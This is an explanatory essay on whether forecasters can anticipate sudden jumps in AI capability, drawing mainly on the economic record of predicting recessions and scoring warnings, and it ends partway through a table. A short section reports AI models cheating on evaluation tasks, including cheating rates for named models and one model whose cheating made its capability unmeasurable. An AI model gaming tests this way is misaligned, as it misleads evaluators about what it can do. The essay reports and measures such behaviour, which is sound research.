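# Can forecasters anticipate sudden jumps in AI capability? Evidence from the record on predicting turning points

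## Turning points, jumps and how a warning is scored

A turning point is the date at which a series of measurements changes from one phase to another, as when an economy stops growing and begins to shrink. Economists have studied turning points since the 1920s, and the long, well-kept record of their forecasts shows that they almost never predict a recession a year ahead. People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem and a much shorter record. They can plot the past capabilities of AI systems and extend the trend, but the trend alone doesn't show when it will end. A government or company that plans for next year's models to be somewhat better than this year's would like some warning if they are going to be far better or behave much worse.

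### What counts as a recession

The simplest definition of a recession is a calendar year in which a country's output fell. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) applied this definition to 63 countries between 1992 and 2014 and counted 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, or 12 percent. The definition is crude because it treats a fall of a tenth of a percent the same as a collapse and misses short downturns in years when output still grew overall. But it can be applied the same way in every country, and it matches the annual growth figures that forecasters publish.

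The United States has a more detailed definition of recession. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, names the months in which economic activity reached a peak and a trough, and the recession is the period between them. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, the decline has to be significant, spread across the economy and longer than a few months, though an extreme result on one criterion can make up for a weak one on another. The 2020 recession lasted only two months, but the committee counted it because the drop was so deep and widespread. Members consider employment, personal income, consumer spending, sales and industrial production, with no fixed weights.

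Newspapers often define a recession instead as two consecutive quarters of falling gross domestic product (GDP). The committee rejects this rule, partly because two very small declines would qualify and partly because the committee does not equate economic activity with GDP. The 2001 recession did not include two consecutive quarters of falling GDP.

Recessions are a plausible comparison for abrupt change in AI because they are rare and costly, and because economists have studied them closely and scored forecasts of them for decades. After the recession that ended in June 2009, NBER notes, US payroll employment did not pass its earlier peak until May 2014. The San Francisco Fed's *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* describes an earlier forecasting exercise that covered 63 countries through 1999 and contained 72 recession years. The lessons may not carry over to AI, however. In *Calling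 Recessions in Real Time* (2010), the economist James Hamilton remarks that if people could have predicted a recession, it probably would not have happened, because firms would have cut their inventories and the central bank would have eased policy sooner. It is not obvious that a forecast of a much stronger AI model would prevent the model in the same way.

### Forecasting, recognising and dating

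When people claim to have "called" a recession, they conflate three tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. Hamilton's notation helps separate them. Let S equal 1 in any month when the economy is in recession, and let *t* be the present month, the last month for which the analyst has data.

- Forecasting means estimating the probability that S will equal 1 in some later month, *t + h*.
- Recognising means estimating the probability that S equals 1 now, in month *t*.
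- Dating means going back to an earlier month, *t − h*, and settling whether S equalled 1 then.

A method can fail to forecast a turning point but still be useful for detecting one that has already happened. From 1988, the economists James Stock and Mark Watson published monthly recession probabilities from a statistical index. The index did not predict the 1990 recession, as Hamilton recounts, but by November 1990, about four months after the business-cycle peak, it signaled that a recession had started.

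Recognising a turning point is hard even while it is happening, because statistical agencies later revise their figures. GDP data as they stood at the end of 2002 show a clear sign of recession, with three successive quarters of decline in 2001. The figures the government published for the same quarters in January 2002, when the recession was already over, gave a much weaker signal. A fair test of any method therefore has to use real-time data, meaning the numbers as first published.

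Dating is the slowest of the three because the committee deliberately waits until it is confident that it will not need to make major revisions. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* calls this approach "retrospective". Since 1980, the committee has announced peaks four to twelve months after they occurred, and troughs eight to twenty-one months after. In two of the six recessions in that period, those of 1990 and 2020, it announced that a recession had begun after the month in which it later decided the recession had ended.

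Weather forecasters use a version of this distinction in their public alerts. The US National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* explains that a tornado "watch" means severe weather is possible in the next few hours, while a "warning" means someone has observed it or expects it soon. For AI, forecasting would mean predicting, before a model exists, that it will perform well above the trend. Recognising would mean testing the new model and finding that it does. Dating would come later, once there were enough further models to show when the course of progress changed.

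### Jumps, trend breaks and thresholds

An abrupt change in AI may be a jump, a trend break or a smooth rise past a threshold, and each is a different forecasting problem.

A jump is a single step that puts a measure well above its past trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of technological history by a group that researches the future of AI, sizes jumps in years of earlier progress:

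size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ past gain per year − years elapsed

Suppose the best machine of five years ago reached 600 units, on a trend that had been gaining two units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is worth 95 years of progress. Measuring jumps in years lets the group compare bridges, explosives and chess programs. It calls jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and jumps of at least 100 years large. Those cut-offs suit long histories. In a field that moves as fast as AI, a two-year jump would be important, but it would fall below the 10-year cut-off.

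The size of a jump also depends on which trend one extends. Assuming linear or exponential growth, AI Impacts found eleven jumps of more than ten years in one measure of the size of Royal Navy warships between 1637 and 1876, and six in another. None of these jumps remains if one fits a hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate itself rises. Anyone who reports a jump should therefore state the trend it departs from.

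A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress, without a single large step. In land speed records, for example, the rate rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour each year around the arrival of the first jet-propelled car, yet no record stood more than ten years ahead of a straight line through all the earlier ones. The same data do contain some modest jumps if they are treated as several separate lines. A jump and a trend break can also occur together. A superconducting material of 1987 was a 140-year jump in the highest working temperature, and afterwards the yearly gain rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin. Trend breaks take longer to recognise than jumps because one data point can reveal a jump, while an analyst needs several to tell a new slope from a run of good results.

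In a threshold crossing, the underlying measure rises smoothly and only its practical effect is sudden. An AI agent that must get twenty steps right in a row will finish the job about 12 percent of the time if each step is 90 percent reliable, and about 82 percent of the time if each step is 99 percent reliable. Customers would see a useless product become useful, even though developers had seen steady improvement in the steps. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level across the board) gives a similar case with self-driving cars. A car needs a minimum of every driving skill before anyone lets it on the road, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety could then improve abruptly when such cars become common, although the skill had been growing for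 years.

Fast growth can also look like a jump when viewed over a long enough period. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses world output over ten thousand years as its example. The series fits a single accelerating curve, but on a scale of millennia the Industrial Revolution looks sudden. The essay calls such growth "continuous, but fast". It is easier to forecast than a true jump, because the underlying measure can still be extrapolated. The difficulty is knowing the level at which the measure starts to matter.

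### Capability and propensity

A capability is what an AI system can do when it tries to. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having the ability) from performance (displaying it on a given occasion), and tests record only performance.

One example is the length of software task that a model can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses tasks with known human working times to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. METR described this result as on-trend, so the model was an improvement but not a jump.

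A propensity is something a system tends to do, such as cheating. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In November 2026 the rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. The last two are Google models whose reports were dated six days apart.

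The two properties behave differently as quantities, and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into equations. In the standard model of testing, the chance of success on a task is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the system's ability, *b* the difficulty of the task, *a* the sharpness of the transition and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one with a lower limit *b₁* and one with an upper limit *b₂*:

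P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

The result rises and then falls as risk aversion increases. In one example, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a one-in-two chance of $30, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of $500. The middle option has the highest average payoff, at $15. A system with too little risk aversion takes the chance at $500 and one with too much takes the $10, so both get the wrong answer.

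Capability has a natural direction, so "above trend" has a clear meaning in a forecast. A propensity can shift either way and need not follow capability. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model sometimes attempted to cheat in the institute's cybersecurity tests, with no clear rise or fall in the rate as capability grew. AISI thinks the details of training matter a good deal. Researchers also began measuring propensities more recently. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) published rating scales for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to need for power. They note that the European Union's code of practice for AI already points to propensities as something to consider.

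Cheating by a model can distort the measurement of its capability. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent set-up. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Someone who saw only the larger number would conclude that capability had jumped.

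### Scoring a warning

Suppose a forecaster says, on 100 separate occasions, whether some event will happen within the coming year. The numbers here are invented.

| | Event happened | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| No warning | 6 | 86 | 92 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The event happened on 10 of 100 occasions, so its base rate is 10 percent. The forecaster warned of 4 of those 10 events, a hit rate of 40 percent. The forecaster gave 8 warnings in all, and the other 4 were false alarms, so the precision is 50 percent. On 86 occasions there was no warning and no event. Counting these and the 4 hits, the forecaster was right 90 percent of the time.

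That last figure doesn't measure skill, because a person who said "no event" on all 100 occasions would also be right 90 percent of the time without ever giving a warning.

The classic real case is from 1884, when J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, reconstructs the table: 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. Finley was right 96.6 percent of the time. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2 percent of the time. The same is true of recession forecasts. The year-ahead consensus that An and colleagues examined was right in 1,150 of 1,306 country-years, while forecasting no recession every time would have been right in 1,153.

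The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a remedy that same year. His score is the hit rate minus the share of quiet periods in which the forecaster raised a false alarm. Someone who always warns or never warns scores zero, and Finley scores a respectable 0.52. But *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, explains that when events are rare, correct negatives dominate and the score approaches the hit rate. Finley's 72 false alarms lowered his score by less than 0.03 because they were spread over 2,752 quiet periods. Yet 72 of his 100 warnings were false, so precision needs to be reported alongside the hit rate.

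Precision also depends on the base rate, even when the forecaster's skill stays the same. The invented forecaster above catches 40 percent of events and raises a false alarm in about 4.4 percent of quiet periods. If the event were ten times rarer, 1,000 attempts would include 10 events, and the forecaster would have 4 hits and about 44 false alarms. Precision would fall from one in two to one in twelve.

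Lead time is the interval between a warning and the event, and it is negative if the warning comes after the event began. The NBER committee announced the peak of December 2007 on 1 December 2008, a lead time of minus twelve months. Scoring a warning also requires a fixed window, because a recession always arrives eventually and a warning without a deadline could never be wrong. One model that Hamilton describes, by the economist Jonathan Wright, estimates the chance of a recession in any of the next four quarters. Turning such a probability into a warning requires a cut-off. A lower cut-off can catch more events, and catch them earlier, but it usually produces more false alarms.

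## Forecasts made before recessions and how they turned out

An and colleagues compared their 153 recessions with forecasts that private analysts had published beforehand. The forecasts come from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys analysts in each country, usually every month, and publishes their average answer as the consensus. There are 24 consensus forecasts of each year's output growth, the first from January of the year before and the last from December of the year itself. An and colleagues count a recession as forecast if the consensus growth figure was below zero, and they check this at four dates. The hit rates and precision below are calculated from their counts.

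| Date of forecast | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Hit rate | Precision | Growth too high by (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, year before | 5 | 148 | 8 | 3% | 38% | 5.9 |
| October, year before | 14 | 139 | 18 | 9% | 44% | 4.8 |
| April, same year | 84 | 69 | 27 | 55% | 76% | 2.0 |
| October, same year | 118 | 35 | 33 | 77% | 78% | 0.4 |

Nine months before the recession year began, forecasters caught about one recession in thirty. Their few warnings were still informative, since 5 of the 13 (38 percent) came true, against a base rate of 12 percent. The share of recessions they caught rose steeply only between October of the preceding year and April of the recession year, and by then the downturn had often started. Most of the improvement therefore came from recognising recessions that were already under way.

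Forecasters also underestimated how deep recessions would be. Their earliest forecasts for recession years were off by an average of 4.7 percentage points in advanced economies and 7.4 in emerging ones (last column). In January 2008, analysts expected the US economy to grow by about 3 percent in 2009, but it shrank by about 3 percent. Between April and October of the year before, forecasters lowered their growth forecasts for 134 of the 153 recession years, but only by about one point on average. Such cuts are a poor warning sign because the average forecast for all years, good and bad, also drifts down over time.

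Forecasts of growth below zero are a demanding test of whether analysts saw a recession coming. If an analyst raises her estimate of the chance of a recession from 12 to 35 percent, her central growth forecast will usually stay positive, and the test will record no warning. The 3 percent hit rate therefore shows that analysts almost never made recession their main expectation a year ahead, not that they saw no risk. Participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters give probabilities directly. *The Anxious Index*, from the Philadelphia Fed, describes one of the survey's measures, the average probability that output will fall in the following quarter, which often rises just before a recession. It stood at 32 percent in February 2001, a month before that year's recession began, which gave some warning, but only weeks ahead.

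The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which publishes forecasts each April and October, did no better. It missed 147 of the 153 recessions in its April forecasts the year before the recession, and still missed 40 in its October forecasts in the recession year. Across all years, its errors and those of the private consensus have a correlation above 0.9.

Forty of the 153 recessions fell in 2009, during the global financial crisis, so they are not independent tests, and that one crisis weighs heavily in the totals. The record is worse without the crisis years. Of the 70 recessions before 2008, the consensus forecast predicted none in April of the year before and one in October. All 5 recessions predicted in April of the year before were among the 83 from 2008 onward. Forecasters also became quicker to recognize a recession year once it had started. By April of the year itself, they had recognized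 36 percent of the recessions before 2008 and 71 percent of the later ones.

Loungani's *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts*, a 2000 working paper published in a journal the next year, had already reported this finding. It examined consensus forecasts from 1989 to 1998 and called the record of failure to predict recessions "virtually unblemished". According to the San Francisco Fed, the study included 72 recession years. In April of the year before, forecasters expected growth in all but two of them, Russia and Ukraine in 1996. By October of the recession year, they had recognized 50 of the 72 recessions. Loungani also co-wrote the 2018 paper, and the two samples share much of the 1990s, so the later recessions are the real second test of the finding.

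### Booms and recoveries

Forecasters also miss booms. An and colleagues find 175 booms, which they define as years in which a country's growth was more than one standard deviation above its average. Even in December of the boom year, forecasts were still about 1.5 percentage points too low. These missed booms are the closest economic parallel to AI progress speeding up when forecasters expected it to stay steady.

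Forecasters appear to predict recoveries better than recessions. According to the San Francisco Fed, growth forecasts for 26 industrialised countries made in April of the year before were off by an average of 3.5 percentage points for recession years and only 0.1 for recovery years. But most of those recessions lasted less than a year, so an analyst who always forecast normal growth for the following year would usually have been right. This method failed when a recession lasted longer. Throughout 1991, forecasters expected normal growth in Britain in 1992, and they realised only in mid-1992 that the recession had run into a second year.

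### Statistical models published as events unfolded

A statistical model can look excellent on the data used to build it, so the fairest test is to publish its forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Stock and Watson did this with the index that missed the 1990 recession. Its forecasts three and six months ahead had looked very promising on past data, according to Hamilton, but during the recession its forecast probability of recession never rose above 50 percent.

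One of the index's main components was the gap between interest rates on commercial paper (short-term company debt) and on Treasury bills. The gap had widened sharply before every recession in the original sample, but it hardly moved in 1990. In *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions With Leading Indicators*, Stock and Watson (1992) blamed the index's failure on its use of financial variables in a recession that was not caused by particularly tight monetary policy. Of the 45 economic indicators they then checked, almost all had failed to forecast the downturn, and the few that succeeded had given unclear signals before the recessions of the 1970s and 1980s. In a later version of the paper, they list building permits, consumer expectations and stock prices among the successes, and add that the hard part would have been picking them out in advance.

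Stock and Watson (2003) found in *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Perform During the 2001 Recession?* that housing starts and consumer sentiment gave no early warning of that recession, although closely related measures had done well in 1990. Stock prices pointed to slower growth, but no indicator predicted how sharp the slowdown would be. Stock and Watson had by then added a second index that didn't use interest rates. Its estimate of the probability of recession six months ahead stayed below 20 percent throughout 2001, while the original index peaked at 35 percent in October, seven months after the recession began. Forecasts that combined many indicators did somewhat better than one based only on past growth. Anyone choosing a leading indicator for jumps in AI capability would have far fewer past cases to learn from.

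*The 2001 US recession* (2004), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, provides some contrary evidence. It compared several models and found that those using an official-style composite of leading indicators performed particularly well, even on real-time data. But the comparison covers only one recession and was made afterward, and a forecaster in 2000 would have had to know which model to trust.

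Many later researchers turned to something simpler, the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates. In Jonathan Wright's model, the chance of a recession within four quarters is

P = Φ(−2.17 − 0.76 × (ten-year yield − three-month yield) + 0.35 × federal funds rate)

The yields are interest rates on US government debt. The federal funds rate is the overnight interest rate that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, steers. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the two yields are equal and the funds rate is 5 percent, the formula gives a probability of 34 percent. If the three-month yield is instead half a percentage point above the ten-year yield, the probability rises to 48 percent. With the same gap and a funds rate of 2 percent, it is 14 percent.

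The website Political Calculations published the model's results every week from April 2006 to August 2008. The estimated probability of a recession peaked at 50 percent on 4 April 2007, then fell without interruption to 10 percent on 20 August 2008. By then the economy had been in recession since December 2007, and some of the worst months in half a century were about to follow. The peak was reasonable, since it gave even odds for a period in which a recession did start. The later fall is harder to defend. The formula uses only interest rates, so when the Federal Reserve cut short-term rates in response to the crisis, the estimated probability fell.

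### The recession forecast for 2023

Nearly all the failures so far are recessions that forecasters missed. Economists made the opposite error in 2022 and 2023, when they widely predicted a US recession that didn't happen.

Much of the case rested on the yield curve, which plots interest rates on government debt against the length of the loan. Investors normally receive higher rates for longer loans. When short-term rates rise above long-term ones, the curve is inverted, which may mean investors expect a weak economy and lower rates. *The Yield Curve… Again* (2024), from the Canadian bank BMO, reviews the record of the gap between ten-year and three-month rates, excluding the pandemic recession of 2020. An inversion preceded each of the seven recessions from 1969 on by 6 to 17 months. No inversion preceded the recessions of 1957 and 1960, and the inversions of 1966 and 2022 were not followed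 by recessions. The hit rate (the share of recessions preceded by an inversion) and the precision (the share of inversions followed by a recession) were therefore both 7 in 9.

On those figures, the curve was about as precise as the consensus in October of the recession year, and it gave about a year's notice. But the comparison favors the curve, because analysts already knew about some of the seven recessions it caught when they chose this gap as a predictor, whereas the consensus forecasts were all made in advance.

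The ten-year rate fell below the two-year rate in July 2022 and below the three-month rate in November. Past lead times between such inversions and recessions pointed to a recession by the middle of 2024 at the latest. Many economists expected one sooner. *Over two thirds of economists believe a recession is likely to hit* (Bove, 2022) reported in June 2022 that most of the economists surveyed foresaw a recession in 2023. By October, the average probability of a recession within a year in a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 66 economists had risen from 49 to 63 percent (Joselgina, *US Economists Say "Probability of Recession Within One Year Rises from 49% to 63%"*). The same month, *Forecasts for U.S. Recession Within Year Rise in Blow to Biden* (Time, 2022) reported that a Bloomberg Economics model put the probability of a recession within twelve months at effectively 100 percent. The recession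 probability from the New York Fed's yield-curve model reached 70.85 percent in May 2023, its highest since 1982 (Benzinga, *US Economy Alarmed*).

The recession forecast for 2023 did not happen, and growth beat expectations. Carlsson-Szlezak and Swartz (2023), in *Economic pessimists’ bet on a 2023 recession failed*, noted that the consensus odds of a recession stayed at 65 percent for most of the year, even as forecasters raised their growth figures by two percentage points. The yield curve failed as a recession signal, and so did other familiar indicators. Clifford (2024), in *How were so many economists wrong on whether we’d have a recession?*, cites Ryan Boyle of the bank Northern Trust, who pointed to a long decline in temporary employment that began in early 2022. Employers usually let temporary staff go first, but this time permanent jobs did not fall afterward.

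Whether this counts as a false alarm depends on which forecast one scores. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022), the 38 participants put the chance of falling output at between 43.5 and 49.4 percent for each quarter of 2023, but their median forecast for the full year was growth of 0.7 percent. Under the rule An and colleagues used, these forecasters correctly predicted no recession.

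Economists have since tried to explain the curve's false alarm. BMO suggests the curve now inverts more easily because the central bank's inflation target and its large purchases of long-term bonds have held down long-term rates. Econbrowser's *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026) summarises a statistical study by Menzie Chinn and Laurent Ferrara. Over the full sample, the curve alone accounts for 0.26 of the variation in whether the US was in recession, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. Adding the debt service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, raises the figure to 0.57 and removes the false alarm. Even a version estimated only on pre-2020 data predicts the recessions of 1990, 2001 and 2008 and no recession in 2024.

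This fix is better than most because other researchers had proposed the ratio in 2020, before the curve gave a false signal. But Chinn and Ferrara chose it from several candidate variables when they already knew the outcome. Another candidate, expected unemployment, also brings the 2024 probability below their 40 percent cut-off, but it misses the 2008 recession. Stock and Watson's index had also fitted past recessions well, and the new equation won't be tested until the next downturn.

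### What a score can establish

An event forecast at 65 percent should fail to happen about one time in three, so one year without a recession does not refute the forecast. The Brier score, a common way to grade probabilities, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Because no recession came, the 63 percent forecast in the *Wall Street Journal* survey scores 0.40, and a forecast of certain recession would have scored 1. The New York Fed's *How Uncertain Is the Estimated Probability of a Future Recession?* (2025) counts twelve US recessions since the Second World War, or one every 64 months. That rate alone implies about a 19 percent chance of a recession starting in any given year, a forecast that would have scored 0.04 for 2023.

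In April 2007 the ranking was reversed, with Wright's 50 percent forecast scoring 0.25 and the 19 percent forecast scoring 0.66. The US has a recession about every five years, so separating a skilled forecaster from a lucky one can take decades, and by then the economy may have changed. Monthly surveys don't solve this problem because successive forecasts are mostly about the same outcome. Pooling many countries helps, but less than the total number of recessions suggests if a quarter of them share one cause.

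The shortage of cases also makes the probabilities imprecise. In April 2025, New York Fed researchers estimated a 51 percent chance of a recession starting within a year, with a 68 percent confidence interval from 39 to 64 percent. Their model with one extra variable gave 75 percent for the same period. Chinn (2026), in *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth*, still reported continued growth and a low probability of decline. Even a clear outcome would provide little evidence about whether 51 or 75 percent was the better estimate.

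A consensus forecast of growth for next year gives almost no information about whether a recession is coming, because the consensus was for growth before nearly every recession. When the April forecast was for growth, a recession occurred in 148 of 1,293 cases, or 11.4 percent, compared with a base rate of 11.7 percent.

### Why forecasters miss recessions

An and colleagues offer three kinds of explanation for why forecasters miss recessions: too little information, weak incentives and slow revision. They do not claim to settle which is right, but their results and other research make some versions more plausible than others.

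Forecasters may lack the information to predict a recession because its cause has yet to occur. In January 1990 the consensus forecast for US growth in 1991 was 2.5 percent, and it stayed above 2 percent until Iraq invaded Kuwait in August. Stock and Watson attribute the 1990 recession mainly to consumers cutting their spending in response to the invasion and the jump in oil prices. Economic data from 1989 could not have included these events. Such shocks are hard to identify in advance. Mouynes (2026), in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, graded 135 year-ahead outlooks and found that 16 percent named the event that went on to move markets.

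Financial crises make recessions harder to forecast. Loungani and Tamirisa (2009) studied 78 countries in *How Well Are Recessions and Recoveries Forecast?* They found that in advanced economies, forecasts overestimated growth by 3.0 points in recessions a year after a banking crisis, compared with 1.3 points in recessions generally. But crises don't explain all of the difficulty. When An and colleagues removed recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, the pattern of forecasts hardly changed.

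Forecasters' reluctance to stand apart from their colleagues fits the record better than the popular explanation that they are rewarded for optimism. Analysts with this reluctance will avoid extreme forecasts in either direction, and the San Francisco Fed cites a study of three countries in which the previous month's consensus strongly influenced individual forecasts. The San Francisco Fed also quotes the private forecaster Gary Shilling, who said that most economists "are paid to be cheerleaders". If that were the main cause, IMF staff, who have no clients to please in the same way, should do better than bank economists, and they don't. Rewards for optimism also wouldn't explain why forecasters have trouble predicting booms.

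Slow revision is easier to measure. If forecasters used all their information at once, each change in a forecast would be a surprise, and nobody could predict it from the change before. An and colleagues tested this with an equation whose core is

later revision = α + β × earlier revision

The earlier revision runs from October of the previous year to April, and the later one from April to October. If forecasters used all available information, the earlier revision would not predict the later one, and β would be zero. For the consensus it was 0.35, so when forecasters cut by one point in the spring, they typically cut by another third of a point in the autumn. They seem to have absorbed bad news gradually, as the economist William Nordhaus argued in 1987. In recession years the estimate drops to about 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so forecasters appear to react faster when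 the news is very bad.

This habit is real, but its effect is too small to explain the year-ahead misses. Forecasts for recession years fell by about one point between April and October of the year before, and in October they were still 4.8 points too high. If the 0.35 also held for those earlier revisions, forecasters who incorporated new information immediately would have cut their forecasts by roughly another third of a point.

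Forecasts made a year ahead return to the average, and this explanation fits most of the record. Loungani and Tamirisa found that year-ahead forecasts clustered around each sample's mean growth rate and spread out only as the target date approached. Some economic models build this in by assuming that the economy returns to a steady state. A forecaster who relies on the average will miss both recessions and booms but do well on short recoveries, as the consensus did. Normal growth is still the sensible central forecast when the base rate is 12 percent and there is no good evidence either way. The main cause of the misses is therefore most likely a lack of information, with herding and slow revision as lesser causes.

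### Whether a forecast can prevent a recession

Hamilton argues that a predicted recession would probably not happen, which implies that the recessions on record are the ones nobody saw coming. He compares them to stock prices, which are hard to predict in a well-functioning market because traders have already acted on what they know. This argument gives forecasters a defence that no table of hits and misses can directly refute.

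The prevention defence has two versions. In the first, forecasters issue public warnings and governments then avert the danger. The record should then contain many warnings with no recession after them, but in April of the year before, there were only 8 such cases in 1,306 country-years. In the second, forecasters foresee both the danger and the government's response, so they forecast growth. This version is harder to rule out because it produces no false alarms. But efficient forecasts would then change only in response to surprises, and the 0.35 is evidence that forecasters' revisions were partly predictable. Prevention also does not explain why the consensus still missed 35 recessions in October of the recession year, when most of the year's output had already been produced.

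The 2023 episode looks like a better candidate. Campbell Harvey, who pioneered the yield curve as a recession signal, argues in an interview that firms become cautious and invest less when they see an inverted curve, which slows growth but makes a serious recession less likely (Woods and Ma, 2024, *Are we saying goodbye to the flawless record of this recession predictor?*). Technology companies did shed staff early in 2023. But the economy grew much faster that year than forecasters had expected, and enough caution to avert a recession should have left growth weak. The Federal Reserve also kept raising interest rates, the reverse of the easing in Hamilton's account.

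Some firms may still have avoided trouble by heeding the warning, and no one can observe what would have happened if they had ignored it. A forecaster who wants credit for an averted recession could make the claim testable by publishing two probabilities in advance, one for unchanged policy and one for a specified response.

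## Markov-switching models and how late they detect a recession

Stock and Watson's indexes failed to forecast the recessions of 1990 and 2001, but the part of their system that estimated the current state of the economy did better. Hamilton recounts that on 3 July 2001 they reported a 76 percent probability that the US had been in recession in May. The NBER committee did not announce that recession until 26 November. Hamilton took this as a reason to stop trying to forecast turning points and instead try to recognise them soon after they happen. He uses a Markov-switching model to infer from the data whether the economy is in recession or expansion, assuming fixed probabilities of moving from one to the other. He published the original version in 1989, and since July 2005 he has posted quarterly assessments of the US economy from a simpler version.

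### How the model works

The model assumes that output grows at different average rates in recessions and expansions. Chauvet and Hamilton's *Dating Business Cycle Turning Points* (2006) estimates those rates from US GDP between 1947 and 2004. Growth averaged an annual rate of −1.2 percent in the 45 quarters that NBER had classed as recession and 4.5 percent in the expansion quarters. The standard deviation within each group was about 3.4 points, so the two groups overlap considerably. Hamilton's *The Econbrowser Recession Indicator Index* reports that output grew in 19 of the 45 recession quarters and fell in 10 of the expansion quarters.

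Because of this overlap, one quarter's growth is usually weak evidence. About 20 percent of all quarters were in recession, so an analyst with no other information should start from a 20 percent chance of recession. Growth of −6 percent would make a recession very likely, and growth of 6 percent would nearly rule it out. But growth of 1.0 percent is about equally common in both regimes, so it raises that chance only to 21 percent.

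The model gets much more out of the data by using the fact that regimes persist. After a recession quarter, the next quarter was also in recession 78 percent of the time. After an expansion quarter, the expansion continued 95 percent of the time. If *q* is the probability that the economy was in recession last quarter, the probability for this quarter, before any new data, is

prior = 0.78 × q + 0.05 × (1 − q)

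When the new growth figure *y* arrives, the model updates the prior with Bayes' rule:

P(recession) = prior × f_R(y) ÷ [prior × f_R(y) + (1 − prior) × f_E(y)]

Here f_R(y) measures how common growth of *y* is in recessions, and f_E(y) how common it is in expansions. The result becomes *q* in the next quarter's calculation.

In Hamilton's example, a quarter with 6.0 percent growth is followed by one with 1.0 percent growth. The first quarter's growth, taken alone, implies a 7.4 percent chance that the economy was in recession that quarter. The prior probability of recession in the next quarter is therefore 0.78 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 0.926, or about 10 percent, and growth of 1.0 percent raises it only to 11 percent. If the economy had almost certainly been in recession the quarter before, the prior would be 78 percent, and the same growth would raise it to about 79 percent.

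Chauvet and Hamilton also estimated the model from GDP alone, without using NBER's recession dates. The two regimes it identified had average growth of −0.48 and 4.62 percent and persistence of 74 and 92 percent. These figures are close to those calculated from NBER's dates, which suggests that NBER's division between recessions and expansions reflects a pattern in the data and is not just a convention.

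### Why recognition takes most of a year

Persistence keeps one bad quarter from raising the recession probability too much, but it also delays detection of a real recession. Suppose the model puts the probability that the economy was expanding last quarter at 100 percent, and several average recession quarters follow, each with growth of −1.2 percent. If growth in each regime follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.4, the formula gives a recession probability of 18 percent after the first quarter, 47 percent after the second and 73 percent after the third.

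Chauvet and Hamilton declare a recession when its estimated probability reaches 65 percent, which in this example would take three quarters of data. The government publishes its first GDP estimate about a month after a quarter ends, so they would declare the recession roughly ten months after it began. Most of a year is a typical delay for an ordinary recession. The probability would reach 65 percent after one quarter only in a collapse, with growth of about −5.6 percent in that quarter.

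These are filtered probabilities, which use only the data up to the quarter in question. Smoothed probabilities also use data from later quarters. In the example, the filtered probability for the second quarter is 47 percent, and the smoothed probability, which adds the third quarter's figure, is 72 percent. Recessions persist, so a bad third quarter makes it more likely that the economy was already in recession in the second.

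Data revisions are another reason to wait. Chauvet and Hamilton's filtered probabilities matched NBER's dates closely when they used GDP figures as they stood in 2004, but were considerably less reliable when they re-estimated the model at each past date with the figures available then. They therefore assess each quarter only when the first GDP figure for the next one comes out. Their rule declares a recession when the smoothed probability from this delayed assessment passes 65 percent and declares it over when the probability falls below 35 percent. (Hamilton's later descriptions give 67 and 33 percent.) They date the start to the beginning of the latest run of quarters above 50 percent.

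The table compares the rule with the dates in NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements* and shows how many months after each turning point the announcement came. The rule's calls before 2005 come from a simulation on real-time data, and the later ones are calls Hamilton published.

| Turning point | NBER | GDP rule | Rule's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, January 1980 | 5 | −2 | simulated |
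| Peak, July 1981 | 6 | 7 | simulated |
| Peak, July 1990 | 9 | 7 | simulated |
| Peak, March 2001 | 8 | 11 | simulated |
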